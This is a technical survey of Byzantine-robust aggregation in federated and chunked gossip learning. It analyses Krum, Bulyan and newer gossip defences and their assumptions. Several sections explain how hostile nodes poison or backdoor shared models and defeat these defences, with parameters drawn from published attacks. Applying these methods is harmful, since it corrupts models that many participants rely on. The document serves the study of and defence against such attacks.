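# Byzantine-robust aggregation when no node sees complete model updates

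## Gossip learning and the exchange of models in chunks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the phones, hospitals or companies that hold it. Each computer, or node, trains on its own data and shares only the result, a long list of numbers, with a server or with other nodes. Nobody inspects the data behind those numbers, so a faulty or hostile node can spoil the model for everyone. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods combine the nodes' contributions so that a minority of bad ones does little harm. Several well-known methods, including Krum and Bulyan, compare the contributions and drop outliers, and they need each contribution in full to do this. Some newer systems have no server, and their nodes send one another only pieces of models. Whether a node in such a system can still defend itself depends on exactly what it receives.

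### One round with a server, one round without

A model is a vector *w* of *d* parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning* (Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity, 2019) gives pseudocode for a round of server-based federated learning. The server sends *w* to every node. Each node starts from *w* and runs gradient descent on its own examples, repeatedly adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's error. The node then returns the difference *h* = *w′* − *w* between its new parameters *w′* and the original ones. The server waits for a fixed time, ignores differences that arrive later, averages the rest and adds the average to *w* for the next round.

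A node's update is what it shares after local training. In the scheme above, the update is a parameter change, but in gossip learning it is usually the new parameters themselves. The aggregation rule, here a plain average, is the function that combines several updates into one, and its input vectors are called candidates.

Gossip learning does away with the server. Every node keeps a model of its own, together with the model's age *t*, the number of training examples that the model has processed. At regular intervals the node picks a random neighbour and sends it the model and the age. The neighbour merges the incoming model *w*ᵣ, of age *t*ᵣ, with its own:

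new *w* = (1 − *a*) · *w* + *a* · *w*ᵣ, where *a* = *t*ᵣ / (*t* + *t*ᵣ).

After merging a received model with its own, a node keeps the larger of the two models' ages, trains the merged model on its own data, and later sends the result to a neighbour. The nodes' clocks need not agree. Many later systems work in rounds. In each round, all nodes train, send their models to all their current neighbours, and average the models they receive with their own, usually with equal weights. There is never a single global model. Each node keeps its own, and repeated averaging brings these models closer together.

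In simulations with 100 and 1,000 nodes and equal communication budgets, Hegedűs and colleagues found that gossip learning beat the server-based scheme whenever each node held a random sample of the whole data set (independent and identically distributed, or IID, data). Across all their scenarios, including an extreme non-IID one in which each node saw examples of only one class, the two were comparable. These simulations used small linear models, but *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests of gossip on language models of up to a billion parameters over slow connections.

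### What one bad update does to an average

If a server averages *n* updates and the *n* − 1 honest ones add up to *S*, a hostile node can make the average equal any vector *v* by sending *n* · *v* − *S*. Without knowing *S*, the node can still shift the average by any vector *δ* by adding *n* · *δ* to an ordinary update. Even a thousand honest nodes would not prevent this, since the attacker would only have to multiply *δ* by 1,001.

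The gossip merge has the same weakness, although it averages only two models. If both models have the same age, then *a* is one half, and an attacker that sends 2*v* − *w* turns the receiver's model into *v*. An attacker can also report a very large age *t*ᵣ, which pushes *a* towards 1, so that the incoming model almost entirely replaces the receiver's. The receiver also adopts the false age. Because the algorithm divides the training step size by the age, the receiver's own data then barely changes its model.

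A Byzantine node is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The term covers a phone with corrupted memory, a node that sends random noise to stop the training, and an attacker who knows the defence and chooses values accordingly. It also covers subtler attacks, in which a node runs the protocol correctly on data it has altered. In label flipping, a simple example, the attacker relabels its training examples, such as every 3 as an 8, so that the shared model learns to confuse the two classes.

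A backdoor attack has the narrower aim of making the model give a chosen wrong answer when an input carries a trigger pattern and behave normally otherwise. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) simulates this attack on images of handwritten digits. Byzantine nodes stamped a nine-pixel pattern on 20% of their images and labelled those images 0. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which honest nodes' models give the attacker's label, in this case 0. Accuracy on clean inputs can stay high, which makes a backdoor hard to notice, and the poisoned update need not be large or strange, as *n* · *v* − *S* is.

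### Cutting, sending and averaging chunks

A chunk, also called a fragment, slice, partition or segment, is a subset of a model's parameters sent as one message. Designers have adopted chunks for different reasons, and three designs recur in the literature.

Hegedűs and colleagues designed the partitioned token gossip algorithm to save bandwidth. *Improving Gossip Learning via Limited Model Merging* (Danner, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2023) describes and tests the algorithm, which sends a tenth of a model per message and can therefore send messages ten times as often with the same bandwidth. With the improved merging rule that the paper introduces, however, sending whole models mostly worked better than sending parts, at equal total communication.

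*Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) proposes Shatter, a system that uses chunks for privacy. A complete model reveals a good deal about the data it was trained on. When 100 nodes each trained on 16 photographs and exchanged whole models, a receiver could reconstruct recognisable versions of the photographs, but the reconstructions had no recognisable features once each node split its model into 16 chunks.

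*Boosting Asynchronous Decentralized Learning with Model Fragmentation* (Biswas, Pires and colleagues, 2024) presents DivShare, a method in which nodes send their models in pieces to cope with slow links. A node with a poor connection may take so long to send a whole model that the model is stale on arrival. If the node sends pieces instead, some of its parameters arrive in time. In tests with 60 nodes, DivShare reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, up to 3.9 times as fast as a method that exchanges whole models.

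The simplest way to split a model into chunks is to list all its parameters in order and cut the list into contiguous slices at regular intervals. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) does this and labels each slice with the range of positions it covers. Such a slice tends to hold neighbouring weights from one part of the network. Shatter and DivShare instead assign the parameters at random to disjoint subsets, so each chunk is a small sample of the entire model.

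Whether all nodes split the model the same way matters for defences. In Shatter, a shared random seed fixes the subsets for all nodes and all rounds, so chunk 3 from one node covers exactly the same parameters as chunk 3 from another, and a receiver can compare the two directly. The partitioned token algorithm also fixes its parts in advance. In DivShare, each node splits its model after every local round, and the published algorithm includes no common seed, so two random chunks from different nodes overlap only in scattered parameters.

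In the partitioned token algorithm, each message carries one part of the model to one random neighbour. To regulate traffic, a node gains tokens at a steady rate and uses one for each message it sends. With the settings that Danner and colleagues use, a node that receives a message while holding *a* tokens immediately sends about *a*/10 messages. It never sends a message unprompted when it has nine tokens or fewer, and always does when its account is full at 20. The partitioned version keeps a separate account for each part, and a node that reacts to an incoming part sends the same part of its own, freshly trained model. Parts therefore move quickly through the network and are trained further at each node.

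In Shatter, each real node operates *k* virtual nodes, which are lightweight processes on remote machines, and gives each one a chunk of its model. The virtual nodes of all participants form a random network in which each exchanges chunks with *r* others, and a coordinator redraws this network every round. Each virtual node passes what it receives back to its owner. Outsiders see the virtual node's identifier but cannot tell who owns it. Since the *k* chunks together make up the whole model and each goes to *r* recipients, every parameter leaves the node in every round. Biswas and colleagues call this full sharing and insist on it. When nodes in their tests sent only one chunk in eight per round, accuracy fell 19.8 percentage points below that of the full system. A node in Shatter sends 2 + 1/*r* times as many parameters as in ordinary gossip and 2*k* + *k*/*r* times as many messages. For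 *k* = *r* = 8, that is a little over twice the data in 17 times the messages.

A DivShare node cuts its model into ten chunks and picks six random recipients for each chunk separately. It queues the 60 resulting messages in random order and sends them while it trains for the next round. When that training ends, the node discards any unsent messages and refills the queue with chunks of the newer model. A fast node therefore sends all 60 messages, but a slow one may send only some of them, and chance determines which parameters are left out.

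**The average.** A receiver of chunks has to average parameter by parameter, because it may hold different numbers of values for different parameters. Shatter and DivShare use the same rule. If *R* values for a parameter have arrived,

new value = (own value + sum of the *R* received values) / (1 + *R*).

If a node's own value is 0.2 and it receives 0.5 and 0.8, its new value is the average, 0.5. If it receives only 0.5, the new value is 0.35, and if it receives nothing, it keeps 0.2. A node that receives *R* copies of a chunk therefore holds 1 + *R* copies, including its own. In Shatter, *R* averages *r*, since a node's *k* virtual nodes receive *kr* chunks in total, each with 1/*k* of the parameters, but *R* varies from chunk to chunk and round to round. As in the earlier arithmetic, one bad copy among the 1 + *R* can move the average to any value, for every parameter in that chunk.

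The partitioned token algorithm merges each part of the model as soon as it arrives, rather than first collecting values to average. It weights parts by age, which it tracks separately for each part. When a node merges, it has only its own part and the incoming one, so it has no third value to help identify an outlier. In the 2023 variant, the older part replaces the younger when their ages differ by more than a threshold, which was between 10 and 40 training steps in the token experiments. A Byzantine node would therefore need to exaggerate its part's age only slightly to replace another node's part.

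### What the designs assume about their participants

None of the three designs defends against Byzantine nodes, and their threat models leave out all the attacks that robust aggregation is meant to counter.

Danner and colleagues test the partitioned token algorithm against network failures. They simulate phones that drop out and come back, following real usage records in which about 20% of devices are online at a time. In the simulation, a message is lost if either end disconnects during the transfer. Pham and colleagues, who chose the algorithm as the target of their backdoor experiments, note that the papers behind it address neither attacks nor defences. For DivShare, Biswas and colleagues explicitly assume that nodes follow the algorithm faithfully, and they put both poisoning and privacy attacks out of scope.

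Shatter assumes that nodes are "honest-but-curious": they follow the protocol but try to learn about others' data from the chunks they receive. They do not tamper with parameters or collude, and the network admits only members with verified identities. Biswas and colleagues suggest that Shatter's random network and small chunks would also weaken some active attacks, since a hostile node cannot count on reaching a particular victim. This is plausible for an attacker with one target, but it helps less against one willing to damage whichever models its chunks reach. The paper leaves defences against active attackers to future work.

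### Three ways of not seeing complete updates

"No node sees complete updates" can describe three different conditions. They are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each obstructs a defence in a different way.

In all ordinary gossip, with or without chunks, a node receives nothing from some of the other nodes in a given round. Without chunks, a node with six neighbours receives six complete models and can compare them as whole vectors, as a server would, but this sample is small and may by chance contain many Byzantine nodes.

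A node receives only part of a sender's model. It cannot compute the distance between the full model and another because most of the coordinates are missing.

A node cannot identify which of its chunks come from the same sender, so it cannot join them into larger pieces or treat a suspicious chunk as evidence against others from that sender.

In DivShare, a node receives parts of many models but almost never a complete one. In the standard set-up, each model is split into ten chunks and each chunk goes to 6 of the 59 other nodes, so a given chunk has about a 10% chance of reaching a given node. If no link is slow, a node receives at least one chunk from roughly 39 of the 59 others in a round, and an average of one chunk in ten across all 59. Whole-model gossip with the same traffic would bring it six complete models from six senders. The chance that all ten chunks of one model reach a given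 node is about one in eight billion, so in practice no node has a complete update to inspect. Chunks from the same sender can still be linked, because a DivShare node files incoming parameters by sender. A newer value from a sender overwrites the older one, which as a side effect limits each sender to one candidate per parameter.

Chunks can also be unlinked when none are missing. UnlinkableDFL routes each slice through a chain of other nodes under layers of encryption, and the receiver stores it by position without the sender's name. If every node sent every slice to every other node, each would have all the slices of every model but no label showing which ones belong together.

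| Scheme | Missing senders | Missing parameters | Unlinked chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip with whole models | yes | no | no |
| Partitioned token gossip | yes | yes, one part per message | no, messages travel directly |
| DivShare | yes | yes, about nine tenths of each model | no, the receiver files by sender |
| Shatter | yes | yes | yes, virtual nodes conceal their owner |
| UnlinkableDFL | possible | possible, nodes may send a selection | yes, slices carry no sender |

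The last column is a matter of degree, because the numbers in a chunk can reveal where it came from. Feng and colleagues report that this identifying information remains even with their anonymous routing. In Shatter's tests, an attacker who had every node's training data tried to match received models to the data behind them. The attacker succeeded 36.5% of the time with whole models and 2.5% with 16 chunks. That drop is good for privacy, but a node that wanted to group chunks by sender to screen out a Byzantine participant would face the same difficulty, because its task is much the same as the attacker's.

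## What Krum and Bulyan assume

Krum and Bulyan come from research on training with a server, where one machine receives a complete update from every node. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced Krum, and they published a conference version the same year as *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. In their model the update is a gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, which each honest node estimates from a random sample of data at the server's current parameters *x*. The server combines the gradients *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ with an aggregation rule *F* and takes a step of size *γ*:

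new *x* = *x* − *γ* · *F*(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ).

At most *f* of the *n* nodes are Byzantine. They know the rule and all the honest gradients, and they can coordinate.

### How Krum chooses a candidate

Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine node can control any weighted sum of the candidates, including a plain average. Choosing the candidate with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others stops one Byzantine node but not two. Suppose eight honest candidates lie close to 0 on a line. One attacker sends 1,000, and the other sends 111, which is about the average of all ten. The squared distances from 111 to the rest add up to about 889,000, against about 1,012,000 for an honest candidate, so the rule chooses 111.

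Krum avoids this by ignoring the candidates farthest from the one it is scoring. It has three steps:

1. For each candidate, compute the squared Euclidean distance to every other candidate, which is the sum of the squared differences over all *d* parameters.
2. Add up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the candidate's score.
3. Output the candidate with the lowest score.

With *n* = 10 and *f* = 2, each score covers the six nearest candidates. In the example, an honest candidate now scores near 0 because its six nearest neighbours are also honest. The attacker's 111 scores about 74,000, so it is not selected.

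The proof relies on each score counting only the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. Each candidate has *n* − 1 others around it, so its score leaves out *f* + 1 of them. At most *f* are Byzantine, so at least one of those left out is honest. Any Byzantine candidate counted in an honest candidate's score is therefore no farther away than some honest one, so the distances between honest candidates bound the honest scores. A Byzantine candidate can win only if it scores at least as low as the honest ones. At least *n* − 2*f* − 2 of its nearest neighbours are honest, so it has to lie near them. This lower bound is positive only if *n* exceeds 2*f* + 2.

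### The guarantee and the length of the vector

Let *g* be the true gradient and ‖*g*‖ its length. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent estimates that equal *g* on average, and they write the expected squared distance between an estimate and *g* as *d* · *σ*². Here *σ* is the typical noise in one parameter, and √*d* · *σ* is the typical noise in the whole vector. Their theorem requires *n* > 2*f* + 2 and

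Krum's resilience guarantee assumes that *η* · √*d* · *σ* < ‖*g*‖, where *η*² = 2 · [ *n* − *f* + ( *f*(*n* − *f* − 2) + *f*²(*n* − *f* − 1) ) / (*n* − 2*f* − 2) ]. Here *n* is the number of workers, *f* is the number of Byzantine workers, *d* is the dimension of the model, *g* is the true gradient, and √*d* · *σ* is the root-mean-square distance between an honest worker's gradient estimate and *g*.

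If both conditions hold, Krum's expected output lies within *η* · √*d* · *σ* of *g*, so its angle to *g* is at most *α*, where sin *α* = *η* · √*d* · *σ* / ‖*g*‖. This property, together with limits on how often the output can be very large, is called (*α*, *f*)-Byzantine resilience.

For *n* = 10 and *f* = 2, *η* is 6, so the typical error of an honest gradient must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. If *f* rises to 3, the maximum for ten nodes, *η* rises to 9.1. More nodes do not relax the condition. With the same share of bad nodes, 20 out of 100, *η* is about 36.

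The effect of the dimension *d* depends on how the gradient is spread across the parameters. A model with a million parameters has √*d* = 1,000, so with ten nodes and *f* = 2, the noise *σ* in each parameter must stay below ‖*g*‖/6,000. If the true gradient is about equally large in every parameter, ‖*g*‖ also grows with √*d*, which cancels the effect of dimension. If a few parameters carry most of the gradient but all of them are noisy, extra parameters add noise and almost no signal. A node can reduce the noise by using more examples per gradient, but halving *σ* takes four times as many.

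The condition must also fail eventually in any successful run, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim convergence only to an "almost flat" region, where ‖*g*‖ is no larger than *η* · √*d* · *σ*. Inside that region, Byzantine nodes can exploit the noise to influence which gradient Krum selects.

Later theory replaced this yes-or-no condition with a bound on the error. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly altered Krum, which leaves out *f* rather than *f* + 1 candidates from each score and needs only *f* < *n*/2. It proves that the squared distance between Krum's output and the honest candidates' average is at most *κ* times the average squared distance of the honest candidates from that average, where *κ* = 6(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*). The bound holds however far apart the honest candidates are, but it allows more error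 as their spread grows.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) lower the 6 in Krum's bound to about 5.83 and give a bound for MultiKrum, which averages the *m* candidates with the lowest scores. For ten nodes, two of them bad, *κ* is at most 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for a MultiKrum that averages eight candidates, and no rule can achieve less than a third. Practitioners mostly prefer MultiKrum, which uses more of the honest nodes' updates. Flower, a software framework for federated learning, builds Krum on top of MultiKrum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*).

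### One parameter in a million, and Bulyan's answer

A bound on the distance between whole vectors only loosely limits the change in any single parameter. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this. If honest gradients have noise of standard deviation *σ* in each of *d* parameters, the squared distance between two of them is usually about 2*dσ*². The average of many honest gradients has little noise, so its squared distance from each of them is only about *dσ*². An attacker who starts from that average can add roughly another *dσ*² by changing one parameter by about √*d* · *σ*, and the result is still about as close to the honest gradients as they are to each other. With a million parameters and *σ* = 0.01, that change is about 10, a thousand times the ordinary noise.

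Krum gives an attacker still more room if all *f* Byzantine nodes send the same vector. At the smallest permitted number of nodes, *n* = 2*f* + 3, each candidate's score covers its *f* + 1 nearest neighbours. A Byzantine candidate has *f* − 1 identical copies at distance zero, so only two distances to honest candidates add to its score. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the change an attacker can make then grows with √*f* as well as √*d*. The attacker also does not need to spy on the honest nodes, since it can estimate their average from its own data.

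In tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack ran for only the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data), with 27 Byzantine and 30 honest nodes. Under Krum, the model had still not recovered 950 epochs later. On the CIFAR-10 images, with 18 Byzantine and 21 honest nodes and the attack running throughout, Krum's accuracy was 33% lower at epoch 1,000.

Bulyan, which the same paper introduces, combines a selection of whole vectors with a check on every parameter. It can use various rules for the selection, and the usual choice is Krum:

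1. Run Krum on the candidates, move the winner to a selection set, and repeat with the remaining candidates until the set holds *n* − 2*f* of them.
2. For each parameter separately, take the *n* − 2*f* selected values, find their median, and average the *n* − 4*f* values closest to it.

Bulyan requires *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3. With *n* = 11 and *f* = 2, it selects seven candidates and, for each parameter, averages the three values closest to the median. If the selected values for one parameter are 0.10, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30, 0.35, 5 and 9, the median is 0.30, and Bulyan averages 0.24, 0.30 and 0.35 to get about 0.297. Even if Krum selects both bad candidates, they are a minority of the seven, so the median always lies within the range of the honest values.

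El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the output for each parameter stays, on average, within a small multiple of the ordinary noise in that parameter, so the factor √*d* disappears. The proof estimates the noise in one parameter by dividing the noise in the whole vector by √*d*, which is accurate if the noise is spread evenly across parameters. An attacker would have more room to alter parameters that are much noisier than the rest.

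The Bulyan paper's counting also has a small gap. It justifies *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 by the need for 2*f* + 3 candidates each time Krum runs, but only 2*f* + 1 remain for the last selection. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses a version of Bulyan that selects *n* − 2*f* − 2 candidates and averages *n* − 4*f* − 2 values. If Krum picks the candidates one at a time, the last run has exactly 2*f* + 3 to choose from.

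With 30 honest and 9 Byzantine nodes, the smallest total Bulyan allows for 9 Byzantine nodes, the one-parameter attack had no visible effect on Bulyan's accuracy on either data set. On MNIST, Krum failed at the higher of two learning rates, and at the lower one it withstood the attack but learned much more slowly. Without an attacker, Bulyan trained almost as fast as plain averaging once each node used about 24 images per gradient on MNIST, or 36 on CIFAR-10. Both rules' running time grows with *n*² · *d*.

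### The assumptions, explicit and implicit

The Krum and Bulyan papers state some of the rules' requirements as conditions. Others appear only in the notation, because they hold automatically in a system with a server.

| Assumption | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|
| One place holds all *n* candidates | explicit: a reliable server | explicit: a single master |
| Every honest candidate arrives in time | explicit: synchronous rounds | explicit: attackers cannot delay messages |
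| All candidates cover the same *d* parameters | implicit | implicit |
| At most *f* candidates are bad | explicit, with *n* > 2*f* + 2 | explicit, with *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 |
| Each sender supplies one candidate | implicit | partly explicit: attackers cannot impersonate other nodes |
| Honest candidates are independent estimates of the same gradient | explicit | explicit |
| Honest candidates are close together compared with the gradient's length | explicit | explicit only through the selection rule's own guarantee |

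For the last row, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives Bulyan the same noise condition as Krum, with the same *η*.

Both papers implicitly assume that all candidates cover the same parameters, because they define a candidate as a vector of *d* numbers, and the distance between two such vectors exists only if both have a value in every position. Blanchard and colleagues have the server treat a vector that fails to arrive as all zeros. In their model only a Byzantine node can fail to deliver, so the missing vector is already one of the *f* bad ones. A DivShare node, by contrast, receives about a tenth of the parameters of the other nodes' models, and most of the missing values belong to honest nodes. If it filled the gaps with zeros, the distance between two honest models would depend mainly on which chunks had arrived. Zeros are also less suitable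 for replacing parameters than gradients, since a zero gradient leaves the model unchanged while a model whose parameters are all zero is useless.

Gossip weakens the assumption about honest candidates even when nodes send whole models. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out that with a server, these rules work equally well on gradients or on new parameters. Every node starts from the same global model, so after one training step the distances between models are the distances between gradients multiplied by the step size. In gossip, each node starts from its own model. Two honest candidates then differ because of their training histories as well as their latest samples, so a Byzantine candidate can differ more from the honest ones without standing out. Non-IID data increase the differences between honest candidates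 further, because nodes with different data no longer estimate the same gradient.

Krum and Bulyan assume that at most *f* of the candidates they receive are bad. A server that receives candidates from every node can derive this limit from an estimate of how many nodes in the system are Byzantine, but a gossip node that receives them from six neighbours cannot, because the fraction of Byzantine nodes may be higher among its neighbours than in the whole system.

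The requirement of one candidate per sender depends on identities. In a Sybil attack, an attacker registers many false nodes and can exceed any *f*, with or without a server. The requirement is even harder to check when chunks don't carry the sender's name, as in UnlinkableDFL.

### Attacks on a server that sees everything

Krum and Bulyan are not safe against every attacker, even with full visibility of the updates. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a ten-node test in which Krum chose the malicious node's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker had trained its update to plant a specific error and perform well otherwise, and the final model made that error while still performing well on the rest.

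*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that spreads the damage over all parameters instead of hiding it in one. The Byzantine nodes estimate the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each parameter from their own honest training, and all send *μ* + *zσ* for every parameter. They choose *z* so that a few honest values probably lie farther from *μ* than theirs, on the same side. With 24 attackers among 50 nodes, two such honest values are enough to make the attackers' value the median, and a table of the normal distribution gives *z* = 1.75.

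Krum accepts the malicious vector in the one-parameter attack because, for any *z* below 1, that vector is on average closer to the honest candidates than they are to each other. Its squared distance from an honest candidate is about (1 + *z*²) · *dσ*², while the squared distance between two honest candidates is about 2*dσ*².

On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the nodes corrupt and *z* = 1, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These are relative drops from an unattacked accuracy of 59.6%, so Krum's model ended at about 20%. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift with honest values, although an attacker who knew that the server was averaging could defeat it by sending enormous values. Bulyan's selection step, which uses Krum, worked against it because it can increase the proportion of corrupt updates. In Baruch and colleagues'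 MNIST test, 12 of 51 nodes were corrupt, but if Krum selects all 12, they make up 12 of the 27 candidates that reach the second step.

The same method can plant a backdoor. With 12 of 51 nodes corrupt, a small bright square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image produced the attacker's label in 95% of cases under Krum and 84% under Bulyan. Accuracy on clean images dropped to about 52%, a loss that a server's operator might not notice when training a new model.

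These results are consistent with Krum's theorem. With 51 nodes and *f* = 12, *η* is about 23, so the theorem applies only while the typical honest error is below about 4% of the gradient's length. The collapse in accuracy suggests that training was often outside that range. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves a similar point. If all the Byzantine nodes send the honest average reversed and scaled down, then under certain conditions Krum outputs exactly that vector, and the model takes a small step in the wrong direction.

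Fang and colleagues let the attacker optimise against the aggregation rule. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter of the global model is about to rise or fall, then builds a model shifted the opposite way. The attacker starts with a large shift and halves it until Krum selects the shifted model. The other corrupt nodes send nearly identical models, which lower the shifted model's score and make Krum more likely to select it. With 20 of 100 nodes corrupt, on non-IID data, the error rate of a neural network on MNIST under Krum rose from 11% to 77%. An attacker who knew only the corrupt nodes' data and models still raised it to 75%. Random noise and label flipping had no effect on Krum in the same test. Errors rose less under the coordinate-wise rules, from 6% to 23% for the trimmed mean and to 32% for the median. Fang and colleagues also argue that the attack carries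 over to Bulyan, since Bulyan relies on Krum.

They then tried a defence that does not depend on distances. The server tests the candidates on its own validation data and rejects those that most increase the model's loss, a measure of its error. This worked against the attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not those designed for Krum. Others added a step before the main rule, such as bucketing, which averages random groups of candidates, or nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each candidate with those closest to it. Mixing also needs the distances between complete vectors. Bareilles and colleagues still treat the choice of rule as a trade-off between robustness and performance.

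### The argument from missing visibility

The usual case against Krum and Bulyan in chunked gossip runs as follows:

1. Krum and Bulyan need every node's update in one place.
2. They need every parameter of each update.
3. In chunked gossip, no node receives every update, and no node receives every parameter of the updates that do reach it.
4. Therefore, Krum and Bulyan cannot protect chunked gossip.

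In the published versions of Krum and Bulyan, a server collects every node's update. The theorems require a list of *n* candidates of which at most *f* are bad, but the list need not include every node in the network. A gossip node with six neighbours has seven complete candidates, counting its own, which is enough to run Krum with *f* = 2 or Bulyan with *f* = 1. The difficulty is knowing that at most two of the seven are bad for Krum, or one for Bulyan, and that the honest ones are close enough together.

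Krum relies on the second premise because its distance covers all *d* parameters and its output is one node's complete vector. A chunk is also a vector, so a node could run Krum separately on the copies of each chunk, but that would be a different rule, which might pick different senders for different chunks. Bulyan compares whole vectors only in its selection step, and its second step handles one parameter at a time.

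Even that comparison uses less than the complete updates. Krum needs only the distances between candidates until it has a winner, and the squared distance between two complete vectors equals the sum of the squared distances between their chunks:

‖*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ‖² = ‖chunk 1 of *V*ᵢ − chunk 1 of *V*ⱼ‖² + … + ‖chunk *k* of *V*ᵢ − chunk *k* of *V*ⱼ‖².

A node therefore needs these sums to calculate the scores, but other nodes could in principle each compute part of them. The same holds for Bulyan while it selects with Krum. The second premise is true in the sense that the calculation must include every parameter, but it is less obvious that every parameter must reach the same node.

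Whether the third premise holds depends on the system. It holds in practice for DivShare in its standard set-up. But under full sharing, as in Shatter, the parameters that one node lacks reach other nodes in the same round.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises alone support. They imply only that a node in such a system cannot run Krum or Bulyan as published and rely on the published guarantee. "Cannot protect" could also mean that no adapted version of the rules would reduce the damage, but whether that is true depends on the particular adaptation and attack. A fair comparison would have to account for how badly both rules can fail even when the server sees every parameter.

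## Robust gossip when neighbours send complete models

Gossip with whole models isolates the effect of missing senders from that of missing parameters. In most of the studies below, the update is a node's new parameters, so a candidate is a whole model.

### Byzantine nodes among the neighbours

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) calls the Byzantine share of the whole network irrelevant. The influence of Byzantine nodes depends instead on how much weight honest nodes give to Byzantine neighbours when averaging. If two of 20 nodes are Byzantine, they are 10% of the network but 25% of the neighbours of a node that has eight and links to both. A single Byzantine node linked to every other node contributes directly to every honest node's average, and it can send each neighbour a different model. A large group of Byzantine nodes with few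 links to honest nodes may have hardly any effect.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, simulated networks of 60 nodes in which an attacker chose well-connected nodes to compromise, such as those with the most links. Each compromised node trained on images with a trigger pattern and enlarged its update before sending it. Compromising three nodes (5%) was enough to achieve a high attack success rate on several kinds of graph without lowering clean accuracy. Scale-free graphs, where a few hubs have far more links than the other nodes, were the most vulnerable. The attack still succeeded when the attacker could see only a fifth of the network, and breaking links so that honest updates went missing made it stronger.

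*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under plain averaging, one Byzantine node can shift the model of any honest node by any vector *δ*, however many links separate them. If every node averages nine models, its own and eight others, each step along the path divides the disturbance by nine. To reach a node three links away, the attacker adds 9 · 9 · 9 · *δ* = 729*δ* to an ordinary model, and the shift arrives three rounds later. The models of the nodes in between shift by much more.

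### Honest models that drift apart

In gossip, local training makes honest models diverge, and averaging has to bring them back together. How quickly it does so depends on the graph. A defence that discards unusual models can stop this process altogether.

He and colleagues demonstrate this without any attackers. Their "dumbbell" network has two fully connected groups of nodes joined by a single link. One group trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9. The node at each end of the link receives one model from the other group and many from its own, so the other group's model looks like an outlier. A trimmed mean, a geometric median (the vector with the smallest total distance to the candidates) and UBAR, a gossip defence described below, all plateaued at 50% accuracy, the level of a model that knows only half the digits. Plain averaging did much better because it included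 the other group's model.

IID data did not fully solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, the average of the models within each group was over 80% accurate under the trimmed mean and the geometric median, but the average across both groups was below 30% because the two groups' models were so different. In the digits test, adding a second link between the groups did not help the three filters on its own, but combining it with bucketing brought all three above 50%.

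### Selecting models near one's own

A gossip node has an advantage over a server because it trains its own model on data it trusts and can compare each incoming model with it. Krum instead compares the candidates with one another, so it depends on the honest ones forming a large enough cluster. Guo and colleagues argue that Byzantine nodes can never manipulate the node's own model, which is true within a single round. Over many rounds, however, that model incorporates the models that pass the comparison, so a patient attacker may be able to shift it.

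UBAR, which Guo and colleagues introduce, selects neighbours in two stages:

1. Compute the distance ‖*w*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ‖ from the node's own model *w*ᵢ to each neighbour's model *w*ⱼ, and keep the nearest share *ρ* of the neighbours, where *ρ* is the share assumed to be honest.
2. Test the remaining models on a sample of the node's own training data, keep those whose loss is no higher than that of *w*ᵢ, and average them. If none qualifies, take the one with the lowest loss.

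The node then combines the result *R* with its own model and takes a training step:

new *w*ᵢ = *α* · *w*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) · *R* − step size × gradient.

With ten neighbours and *ρ* = 0.4, four models reach the second stage. That stage can catch a model that is close to the node's own but performs badly, which a distance test would miss. The second stage also explains why UBAR failed on the dumbbell. A model trained only on the digits 5 to 9 performs badly on a sample of 0 to 4, so an honest node from the other group looks like an attacker.

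UBAR needs an estimate of the honest share. BALANCE, from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, does without one. In round *t* of *T*, with the default settings, a node accepts a neighbour's model if

‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖ ≤ 0.3 · e^(−*t*/*T*) · ‖*w*ᵢ‖.

Each node averages the models it accepts and gives that average half the weight in its new model. The maximum distance allowed between an accepted model and the node's own falls from 30% of the length of the node's own model to about 11% by the end of training, because honest models are expected to move closer together as training converges. Aggregation can therefore move a model by at most 15% of its length in an early round and about 5.5% in a late one, however many neighbours are Byzantine.

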